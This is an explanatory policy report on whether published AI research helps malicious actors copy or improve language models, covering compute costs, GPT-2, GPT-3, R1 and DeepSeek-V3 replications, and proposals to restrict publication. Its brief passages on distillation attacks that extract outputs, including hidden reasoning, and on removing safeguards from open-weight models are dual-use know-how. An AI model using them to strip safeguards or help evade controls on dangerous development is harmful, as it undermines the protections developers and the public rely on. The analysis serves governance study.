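# Published AI research as a route for malicious actors to copy or improve AI models

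## The concern and what it assumes

Published AI research consists of the papers, technical reports, code and other public text in which researchers describe how they design and train AI models. Most of it is free to read, and students, companies and safety researchers all rely on it. Someone who wants a powerful model for harmful ends could also use it to copy an existing model or to get ideas for a better one. Some writers on AI policy have therefore proposed that authors, laboratories or governments withhold some of it. Whether that would prevent harm depends on how much of a model someone can build from published text and what else they would need.

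### How a language model comes about

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its designers first choose an architecture, meaning the model's layers, their sizes and the operations that connect them. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture built around an operation called attention, which determines how much each part of the input matters for a prediction. An architecture alone can do nothing useful, because its weights, a very large number of adjustable values, start out more or less random.

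Training sets the values of the model's weights. The developers gather text, filter out duplicates and unwanted material, and run the rest through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The error, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

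Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that software can check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of the recent gain in capability has come from post-training and from using more computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and pre-training runs.

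Besides an architecture, the builder needs a training recipe and compute. The training recipe is the rest of the specification for a training run: the data mixture, the settings, the schedule, the infrastructure that keeps thousands of chips working together, and the post-training steps. Compute is the amount of calculation the run uses, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training produces the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it.

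### What text can carry

Policy analysts usually sort the inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the division with OpenAI's text model GPT-3. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to around 540 gigabytes, designed a model with around 175 billion weights, and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

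A paper can convey algorithms well and data in part, but it cannot convey compute. A competent engineer can work from a few pages of equations or a short program. A paper can also describe a data mixture and link to public collections, but it cannot supply a private archive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates each input by its "excludability", or how easily people can be kept from having it, as high for compute, medium for data and low for algorithms. A chip in use by one person is unavailable to others at that moment, while anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy and reshare it at almost no cost, even after the original host takes it down.

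The same work adds talent as a secondary input. Practitioners learn a good deal from experience that they never write down (tacit knowledge), and reading can't supply it directly.

Published text can, however, reduce the compute a builder needs. An algorithmic insight is knowledge about design or training that gives more capability for the same compute, and its value can be expressed as a multiplier. With an insight worth a factor of 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP reaches a performance that would otherwise take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the worry about published algorithms is that they let malicious actors do more with the chips they already have.

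The published literature varies in form and detail. Preprints, many of them on the arXiv server, typically present a single method with experiments. Laboratories' technical reports describe whole models, but some include the settings while others give little more than test scores. Public code often supplies details that the written descriptions leave vague, and engineers' blog posts cover failures and workarounds that papers tend to omit. Leaked details also become part of the literature once somebody posts them.

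Published research covers the most advanced models less thoroughly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, especially those that companies use only internally. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-2 with those about GPT-4, and predicts that the leading laboratories will become less open. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that if those laboratories neither publish nor leak their research, outsiders will have only the open-source community's methods, "perhaps several months behind the frontier".

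### Four routes to a capable model

Building a model from published text is easy to confuse with three other ways of obtaining one. This matters because a measure that blocks one way may not affect the others.

Someone who works from published research has to build the model themselves, which means assembling data, staff and chips and then paying for the training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

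A malicious actor can avoid all of that by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights are publicly available. A single copy runs on relatively little compute, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Withholding papers does not affect models already released this way.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model with the freedom its developer meant to reserve for itself. The thief needs access to the company's computers or help from an insider, but does not need to know how to train a model. Barnett and Scher (2025) judged in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects fell far short of the security needed to stop a state attacker.

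Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is over distilling someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), extend the accusation to six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. Both accounts come from the side that says it was harmed. If they are right, companies with able researchers and access to all the published literature still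 went to great trouble to get another model's outputs. Either the literature left something out, or using the outputs was a less expensive way to get the same result. The agencies mention shorter timelines and lower costs.

The safety worry about distillation is that the student model gains the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. A company can guard against distillation in its own service. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test of attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable training material. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillation requires a teacher, so it cannot directly produce a model more capable than the best existing one.

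An actor can combine these routes. Someone distilling a model still needs a student model and a training recipe, and both may be publicly available. A malicious project on a small budget would probably start from open weights and alter them with published post-training methods, so published research would supply only the last step.

### Who would use the text, and for what

"Malicious actor" covers groups and individuals with very different resources. A lone individual may have skill and time but little compute. A criminal group has money and perhaps hackers, but it may see no profit in training a model when it can misuse an existing one. A well-funded company that ignores safeguards has chips and staff, though "malicious" doesn't quite fit it, since the harm may come from carelessness. A state can have all of these resources and an intelligence service.

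Writers in this field define malicious actors to suit their proposals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reserves "rogue actors" for terrorist groups and small pariah states, and treats the superpowers separately. Scher considers actors who might break a future international ban on advancing AI. These include covert state projects, established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and rogue academics and other researchers with few resources. He expects this last group to progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all. Some of the work that would break the ban is ordinary, legal research today.

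Malicious actors also differ in their aims. Some may want to copy, or replicate, an existing model, which means building one that performs about as well without having the original's weights. They know the goal is reachable, and they can use published test scores to see how close they are. Actors trying to improve on the best existing model have no such guide. They have to find out which ideas work, alone and in combination, and each attempt uses compute.

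Language models learn from text collected across the internet, including AI research, and AI agents (models equipped with tools such as a web browser) can look up a paper and write code from it. Someone who could not understand a paper might therefore be able to use it with a model's help. Restrictions could also be placed on the models themselves. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of making existing AIs less useful for dangerous AI development, either by "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a trained model, or by training models to refuse to help with it. Scher thinks AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement took effect.

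### Who has raised the concern

Barnett and Scher stated the concern most directly in May 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to build the capacity to halt AI development. They argue that algorithmic secrets could let developers train powerful models with fewer resources or unlock new capabilities, and that companies increasingly keep such insights to themselves for commercial reasons. To keep these secrets from malicious actors, they write, "governments and AI developers may need to restrict what information can be published". The proposal is deliberately tentative. Their document is an agenda of about 400 research questions, and it leaves open, among other questions, which secrets matter most, what protecting them would cost, and what anyone could do about a secret already released.

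Two months earlier, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had treated the issue as a matter of national security. They want states to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, much as states control the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they want to secure research ideas as well as chips and weights. In one of their examples, a researcher at a US company visits an adversarial country, where officials press him or her to disclose confidential ideas before being allowed to leave. To protect ideas, they propose corporate security measures such as vetting staff and limiting access to information. Their proposed international prohibition applies to weights, and would bar anyone from releasing those of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They don't call for security strong enough to stop the most capable adversaries. They argue that keeping secrets from a superpower could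 take years and would drive out foreign talent, noting that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies.

In later MIRI work, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) turn the idea into a list of measures. They say that once critical insights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. They propose protecting algorithmic secrets and banning specified lines of algorithmic research, because chips that escape monitoring grow more dangerous as algorithms improve. They rate both measures at "medium" readiness, meaning real-world use would take significant effort. Scher grants that the secrets are "often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure", and expects secrecy to delay a forbidden project at first but not to give lasting assurance that the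 project hasn't advanced.

Three of these four works come from one institute, and all four are mainly about knowledge that is not yet public. The concern as published therefore applies far better to important new insights than to papers that have been public for years.

### Five assumptions

Suppose an author, a laboratory or a government withholds a text. Five things must all be true for this to prevent harm on balance.

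The concern assumes that the actor has no other way to get the knowledge. Researchers call this the question of counterfactual availability. Another paper might contain the same idea, a second team might discover it independently, a former employee might bring it to the actor, or an AI model might provide it on request.

The concern also assumes that the actor has the chips, data and capable people needed to use published research. An actor without them could not carry out a training run from a published description, so withholding the description would not limit what that actor can do.

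The concern also assumes that the resulting model would add harm beyond what open-weight models already allow. A criminal who spends heavily to rebuild a model no better than a free download has gained very little, except perhaps a model without safeguards, and removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is easier.

The restriction must also remain effective despite leaks, staff who change employers, and publication in countries that do not take part. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that rules on access to information may handicap law-abiding and domestic actors without deterring lawbreakers and foreign actors.

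Finally, restricting publication must prevent more harm than it does to defenders and to science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that independent researchers already find AI models harder to study when developers disclose little, and Scher warns that badly designed restrictions could damage research they were not meant to cover.

All five assumptions have to be true, so moderate confidence in each gives low confidence in the whole. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The assumptions are not independent, however, because an organisation with the chips and staff to use a new insight could often discover, buy or steal it, while an individual who depends on public text seldom has the chips. Restricting publication would matter most for actors with plenty of compute but too little expertise.

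The case for restricting publication also requires weaker assumptions if the goal is to delay malicious actors. A restriction that fails after six months has still delayed them by six months. The value of that delay depends on whether defenders can use the time and whether the restriction also slows their work.

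## Copying a model from its published description

To copy a model from its published description, someone has to write the code, assemble the training text, train the model, and check that it performs about as well as the original. GPT-3 is a useful example. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Several organisations built similar models over the next two years, and Meta, which set out to match GPT-3, published a log of what went wrong.

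### Reading the design and writing the code

The GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, gives the largest version of the model 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. These two figures almost fix the number of weights. In a standard transformer layer, attention uses four tables of weights with width × width entries each. A second component, the feed-forward network, expands each token's representation to four times the width and shrinks it again, which takes another 8 × width² weights. Adding up the layers gives

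parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

where "parameters" is the usual term for the weights. For GPT-3 this comes to 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion. A further table, which turns tokens into numbers, has about 0.6 billion entries, and the sum is close to the 175 billion that OpenAI reported. Two published numbers are therefore enough for a reader to check that they have understood the overall design.

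*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's attempt to match GPT-3 with a model called OPT-175B. Meta copied the number of layers, the width and most other settings from OpenAI's paper, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable training run. *OPT* gives more detail than most papers, including the batch size (2 million tokens per update), the optimiser settings, and the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The rate climbs over the first 2,000 updates and then falls to a tenth of its peak over 300 billion tokens.

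Writing the code for the model itself takes fairly little work. *28th May 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes llm.c, a public program of about 4,000 lines by the engineer Andrej Karpathy that trains the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Karpathy says there that GPT-3's design is almost the same as GPT-2's, except that it processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 1,024.

A large model is harder to program because it doesn't fit on one chip. At two bytes per weight, 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, and the chips Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each. The builder has to divide the model over many chips and keep them exchanging results without long waits. Nvidia had published software for this, called Megatron-LM, which Meta and the builders of several other models of that size used. Because of libraries like this, and more recently AI agents that do the programming, public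 material helps a copier more with the code than with any other step.

### Assembling the data

Descriptions of training data are usually less detailed than descriptions of architecture. The GPT-3 paper lists five sources and the share of each in the mixture, but says little more about two of them than that they are collections of books from the internet. Nobody outside OpenAI could rebuild that corpus, so anyone copying the model had to use a substitute that might not be as good.

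Meta's substitute dataset combined text from an earlier model's training set, a public collection called the Pile, and Reddit discussions. The team removed near-duplicate documents, which were especially common in the Pile, and dropped whole parts of the Pile that tended to make smaller test runs unstable. They kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit thread, which cut that source by about two thirds. About 180 billion tokens remained, so a training run of 300 billion tokens used the average text more than once. Each of these choices affects the finished model, and readers have to make them again if a paper only names its sources. Zhang and colleagues could only speculate that better and more varied data explained why Google's PaLM beat other models even at equal size.

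The cost of data was a lesser obstacle. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 and eight similar models, puts the cost of producing GPT-3's unprocessed training text at about $660,000. It estimates that computing for an average project of this kind cost 31 times as much, with a wide margin of error. Those figures cover pre-training text from 2020 to 2022. Someone copying a current model would also need the examples, problems and automatic checks used in post-training, which companies guard more closely than lists of web sources.

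### Paying for the computation

The number of operations in a training run follows from a second formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. The formula fits models that use all their weights for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those the formula includes only that fraction.

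OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the run needed 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in a well-run training job, some 40% of its rated maximum. At that rate, the run would take about 219,000 chip-hours, or about nine days on a thousand chips. Renting the chips would cost about $440,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or about $660,000 at $3.

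Reported training runs fit the formula fairly well. The run Willison describes took 90 minutes on eight A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and cost $20. It trained a model of 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, which by the formula takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Each chip must therefore have done about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, slightly more than the 1.47 × 10¹⁴ that Meta reached on its far larger cluster of A100s.

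Small numbers of chips are also easy to rent. The instructions for hobbyists in *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025) amount to opening an account with a cloud company, setting up login keys and placing a storage volume in a data centre where the desired machines are often available. A customer who wants a thousand chips at once has to negotiate for them, and will be much more visible.

The $440,000 covers only one training run in which nothing goes wrong. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI's final GPT-3 run cost $12 million in compute, or $49 million including failed runs and preliminary experiments. The corresponding estimates for OPT-175B, trained two years later on newer chips, are $1.7 million and $6 million. Experiments and failures therefore multiply the cost by three and a half to four, though this multiplier rests mostly on Cottier's judgement and one expert's opinion.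 Applying it to the H100 figure gives a project budget of roughly $1.5 million to $1.8 million. Someone who wanted GPT-3's performance without its exact design could spend less by using more efficient methods published since.

A budget of that size would pay for training a model like GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, nearly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. On the same assumptions, training Grok 4 would take about 350 million chip-hours and $700 million, and 100,000 H100s would need almost five months. Even with a paper describing Grok 4 in full, very few organisations could afford to train it, though a small company could afford to train GPT-3.

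### Training, debugging and tacit knowledge

Most published accounts of training describe the run that worked, but Meta's, by Zhang and colleagues, also covers what went wrong. At the best speed they report, their 992 chips would have finished 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP in 25 days, but they dealt with hardware failures over two months. They restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and estimate that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. They took more than 100 machines out of service. After each manual stop, they ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the weights.

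The training loss, which should fall, also began to climb several times without recovering. The team found that they could rescue the run by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate. They chose a copy from a point where the scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero was still at a healthy level, and after which the numbers in the model's final layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler optimisation procedure, but progress stalled and they switched back. Early in the run, they lowered the cap on the size of the updates from 1.0 to 0.3. Because the team repeatedly changed the learning rate to rescue the run, OPT-175B did not follow the smooth schedule in the plan. A reader who had only the plan would have met the same problems without knowing how the team fixed them.

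The literature tends to omit tacit knowledge, such as which warning signs matter and what to try first. Some of it could be written down in a page. The rest is judgement that engineers develop through practice and use, for example, when deciding whether a jump in the loss will pass. Tacit knowledge also includes the results of failed experiments. A team that has tried ten data mixtures to find one that works knows which nine to avoid, but a newcomer may still spend money testing them.

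Rethink Priorities estimates that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needs at least two years of collective experience in training models with billions of parameters, including making such runs efficient and debugging them. Money can replace some of this skill. The study estimates that with a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people with two years of such experience between them could have done it, because they could afford more failures and less efficient code. These estimates come from a simple model and have wide margins of error, but the trade-off is plausible. A rich organisation can pay for its mistakes or hire experienced people, but an individual can do neither, so the need for tacit knowledge would mainly stop individuals.

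Tacit knowledge also becomes public over time. After Meta released its logbook and code, other teams could read about problems that had taken Meta two months to work through. Lack of tacit knowledge is therefore less of a barrier to a training run of a size others have documented than to one at the current frontier, where companies run far larger clusters and say less about them.

The last step is testing the copy, which is harder than comparing its scores with the published ones. Zhang and colleagues reused OpenAI's prompts and tried to rebuild its test procedure. On one reading test, they could not reproduce GPT-3's published result even when they queried GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid service, which suggests that the two teams ran the test differently. If a copy scores lower than the original, its builder may not know whether the copy is worse or the test was run differently.

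### GPT-2: two copies from one paper

GPT-2 was the first prominent test of whether outsiders could copy a language model that its developer had held back. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI withheld the weights, dataset and training code because it was concerned that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It did publish a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

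Within four months of OpenAI announcing GPT-2, a computer science undergraduate in Munich had tried to copy it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never worked with transformers or with Google's specialised chips, called TPUs. Google lent him a cluster of TPUs for free through a research programme, and he describes it as more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He spent some of the 200 hours on faults that no paper would mention. For example, Google's documentation described a function for linking several chips, and he searched for his own mistake for hours before discovering that nobody had written the function yet.

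Leahy listed the details he had to guess. OpenAI's paper left him unsure of the learning-rate schedule and of how the company had used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training. It also did not explain how OpenAI had joined separate web pages into training examples. He collected his own web pages and replaced the usual optimisation procedure with one that needed less memory. He then announced a replication without measuring the model properly.

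Leahy later tested his copy with OpenAI's help, and it performed much worse than GPT-2. The tests measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. According to Leahy's *Addendum*, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and the copy 43.79. Leahy doubted that his model generated text even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. His model had the right number of layers and he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed the result on differences in settings and training setup. He believed he had found the faults and could fix them easily, but he decided not to continue and did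 not release the model.

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University had more success copying GPT-2, though they had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. The training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again provided the computing. The students too had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and they tried several times to get details from the GPT-2 team without success. They released their weights, partly to show that withholding GPT-2 had little point when so many others could rebuild it.

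Both projects started from the same OpenAI paper, but the Brown students adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and kept nearly all of its settings. Leahy had worked out much of his setup himself. This is the most obvious difference between the projects, and it fits what Leahy said about his own failure, though two cases cannot prove that it explains the different results. The Brown result is therefore weaker evidence of what a novice can do with a paper than the students claimed, because these two capable novices also had a tested program from another team and $50,000 of donated computing.

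OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. Withholding them had kept the public from getting a working equivalent for about six months.

### GPT-3: two years and a disputed success

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2 and took longer to copy. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. But Rethink Priorities found that 23 months passed before anyone who had set out to replicate GPT-3 succeeded and published the result. The first was Meta, which published OPT-175B in May 2022 after its core team of 11 people had dealt with the failures described above. The study found one other explicit attempt, by EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy had helped to found. EleutherAI relied on donated computing, and its largest model reached 20 billion parameters, about a ninth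 of GPT-3's size.

Whether Meta succeeded depends on the test. Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tasks and did worse on a few others. With one or several examples in the prompt, a setting in which GPT-3 had been especially impressive, OPT-175B's average score was lower than GPT-3's. Rethink Priorities counts a model as a replication if it has the same architecture and its benchmark results are within 2% of the original's. Users soon complained that the gap between OPT-175B and GPT-3 was much larger in practice than the scores suggested, and Cottier later said that he would probably no longer class OPT-175B as a successful replication. If it wasn't one, nobody had deliberately replicated GPT-3 by the end of his study in late 2022, although several organisations had surpassed it with their own designs. Strong teams evidently found it easier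 to build an equally good model than to reproduce a particular one from an incomplete description.

Cottier concluded that limited access to compute did the most to slow the spread of GPT-3-like models, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise. He found that a lack of data or algorithmic insights mattered little, mainly because most insights were public. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model in the first two years after GPT-3 came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included one. Universities, small groups and government laboratories had access to the same papers, but none of them built such a model alone.

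Working without the unpublished details slowed some teams more than others. Cottier estimates that access to OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks. Meta had more engineers, with more experience, and they could work out most of what was in the code themselves.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1: copying without a paper

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that results improved both with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model, and users could not see the raw reasoning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and, in DeepSeek's own tests, roughly matched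 o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the method.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, takes this as evidence that outside groups can reproduce an advance when they know little about how it works. Competitors learned from OpenAI's brief announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, which made it reasonable to commit staff and chips to the problem and to continue after early failures. They also had published scores to aim for. Research teams spend much of their effort on ideas that don't work, and knowing that another team has succeeded can save them a large part of that effort even when the method stays secret.

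GPT-3 had a similar effect. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and open-source tools. DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and chips, but Cottier thinks they were held back because they had not grasped how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. He estimates that without the relevant OpenAI papers, another organisation would have needed about six months to develop a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discover the regularities behind it, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

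A laboratory that hides its method but advertises the result may therefore still reveal the most valuable information. This is hard to avoid if the laboratory wants to sell the model, because customers need to know what it can do.

However, R1 is a single case, and DeepSeek was better equipped than most readers of OpenAI's announcement. It had a strong base model, a large cluster and a research staff that had already published on reinforcement learning for mathematics. It may also have used OpenAI's models directly, since OpenAI said soon after R1's release that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling them. Teams that tried to match o1 and failed had little reason to publicise it, so DeepSeek's quick success probably makes the task look easier than it was. The case is good evidence that secrecy about methods does not hold back a well-equipped competitor for long, but much weaker evidence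 about anyone else.

### Who would still copy from papers

A malicious actor who wants a capable model can usually download one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Someone who starts copying a closed model on the day of its release therefore has about four months before an equally good model is likely to be available for free. Of the copies described above, only R1 appeared that quickly, and it was itself an open-weight release. Meta needed almost two years. A copier who takes a year will probably end up with a worse model than the free ones available by then.

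The difference in effort is just as large. Rethink Priorities estimated that one instance of BLOOM, an open-weight model of about GPT-3's size, would cost $240 a day to run on rented machines and could generate 150 million words in that time. A strong computer science graduate with one relevant course could set it up in three months. Rethink Priorities judged that hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model independently, when only about a dozen organisations had built one.

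The four-month lag is an average that depends on how Epoch measures capability, and a model can do better in tests than in use, as OPT-175B did. The lag also covers only models that companies have released, and it would grow if the main open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights. This changes little for most malicious actors, because a group without a large cluster would be unable to close the gap by reading published research even if the best free model were a year or two behind.

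Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps actors who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not discover it themselves. They call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone" and point out that it differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight mainly helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones can reconstruct it from the paper, and weights help those who cannot pay for training. By this reasoning, a lone individual or a criminal gang gains from weights, and perhaps from code, but very little from the paper alone.

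The remaining actors have their own chips and engineers. A government might distrust a foreign company's weights, which could contain hidden behaviour that is hard to detect, and prefer to train a model whose whole history it knows. It might want a model trained on secret or dangerous material, although further training of an open-weight model would usually achieve this for much less money. It might also expect the supply of free models to end. For any of these reasons, it might train a model from scratch using published recipes, but a state that could afford to do so would have other ways to obtain the knowledge, including recruitment and espionage.

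Papers can also indirectly help actors who could never carry out the published methods themselves. Developers of open-weight models read the same literature, have the resources to use it, and release the resulting models for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1. Withholding a paper might delay such a release, but only if the open-weight developers could not find the method themselves, and R1 suggests that the best of them often can.

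The most serious reason for an organisation to copy a model it could download is to learn how to train one. A team that has reproduced a known model has working code, a tested cluster, and engineers who have seen a large training run fail and recover. The copy may be obsolete by the time it is finished, but the team can then use the same code and cluster to train a model that nobody has published.

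## Improving a model with published methods

Someone copying a model works towards a known design, but building a better model than any now available requires choosing among thousands of published ideas, most of which have results showing an improvement over some earlier method. The papers seldom include tests of an idea combined with the others or in a much larger model, so how much they help a malicious actor depends on how many experiments are still needed and how large those experiments must be.

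### Testing ideas alone and together

Researchers usually test an idea by training small models that differ in one component, which they call ablation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. They tested several ideas that current models use, including newer ways of normalising the numbers inside a model and of encoding each token's position. Most gains were below 2, and the learning-rate schedules they tried hardly differed in effect.

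Gains also shrink when methods are combined. Multiplying the gains measured for each change separately predicts that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the design that preceded transformers in language modelling. When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes at once, they measured a 7.9-fold reduction. A builder can't test every combination, since 20 candidate ideas, each either used or left out, make about a million different models. Experienced teams are good at guessing which combinations to try, which is another piece of tacit knowledge.

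A fair test also needs good settings, because an idea that fails may only have had the wrong learning rate. Before their main experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tested every design at 11 sizes, with eight learning rates at each size. They still found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with large batches using SGD, a simple optimisation procedure. Yet another team had already shown that SGD performs almost as well as the standard procedure when the settings are right.

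### The mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model from which DeepSeek later made R1, and it shows what one published method, the mixture of experts, can contribute. An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every weight to process every token. A mixture of experts replaces most of the feed-forward networks with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small component called the router scores each expert for the token, sends the token to the highest-scoring experts, and adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. In DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and one further expert processes every token.

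The router learns its scores during training, and it can end up repeatedly choosing the same few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this by adding a penalty to the loss, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a correction to each expert's score. It lowers the correction when the expert has received too many tokens and raises it when the expert has received too few. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, not the weight given to their outputs.

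DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. With the compute formula from the previous section, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same text, or 18 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on other teams' measurements, estimate that a mixture of experts makes training about twice as efficient. By that estimate, a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would have taken around 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 18-fold difference in compute doesn't measure the gain in efficiency, because it compares models with the same number of parameters. A dense model of that size would probably be better than DeepSeek-V3, since it would apply all its weights to every token. The method also saves no memory. At one byte per weight, 671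 billion weights fill more than eight 80-gigabyte chips, and the chips have to keep sending tokens to one another as the router assigns them.

DeepSeek-V3 as a whole took far less chip time to train than a comparable model. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare its 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that performed about as well or worse. The elevenfold difference comes from several changes, including lower-precision arithmetic, a form of attention that needs less memory, and different data. DeepSeek's figures are at least consistent with one another, though some observers doubted them. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, which implies about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. That rate is plausible for the chips it used, H800s, which are a version of the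 H100 with slower connections between chips.

DeepSeek calculated its stated cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company says that this excludes its earlier research and its ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. *How DeepSeek Did It* notes that it also excludes salaries, buying and labelling data, and failed runs, and heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that the published figure is probably a small part of the total cost. Training such a model also takes skilled staff, and according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, only three to five other laboratories in the world had done this kind of engineering well.

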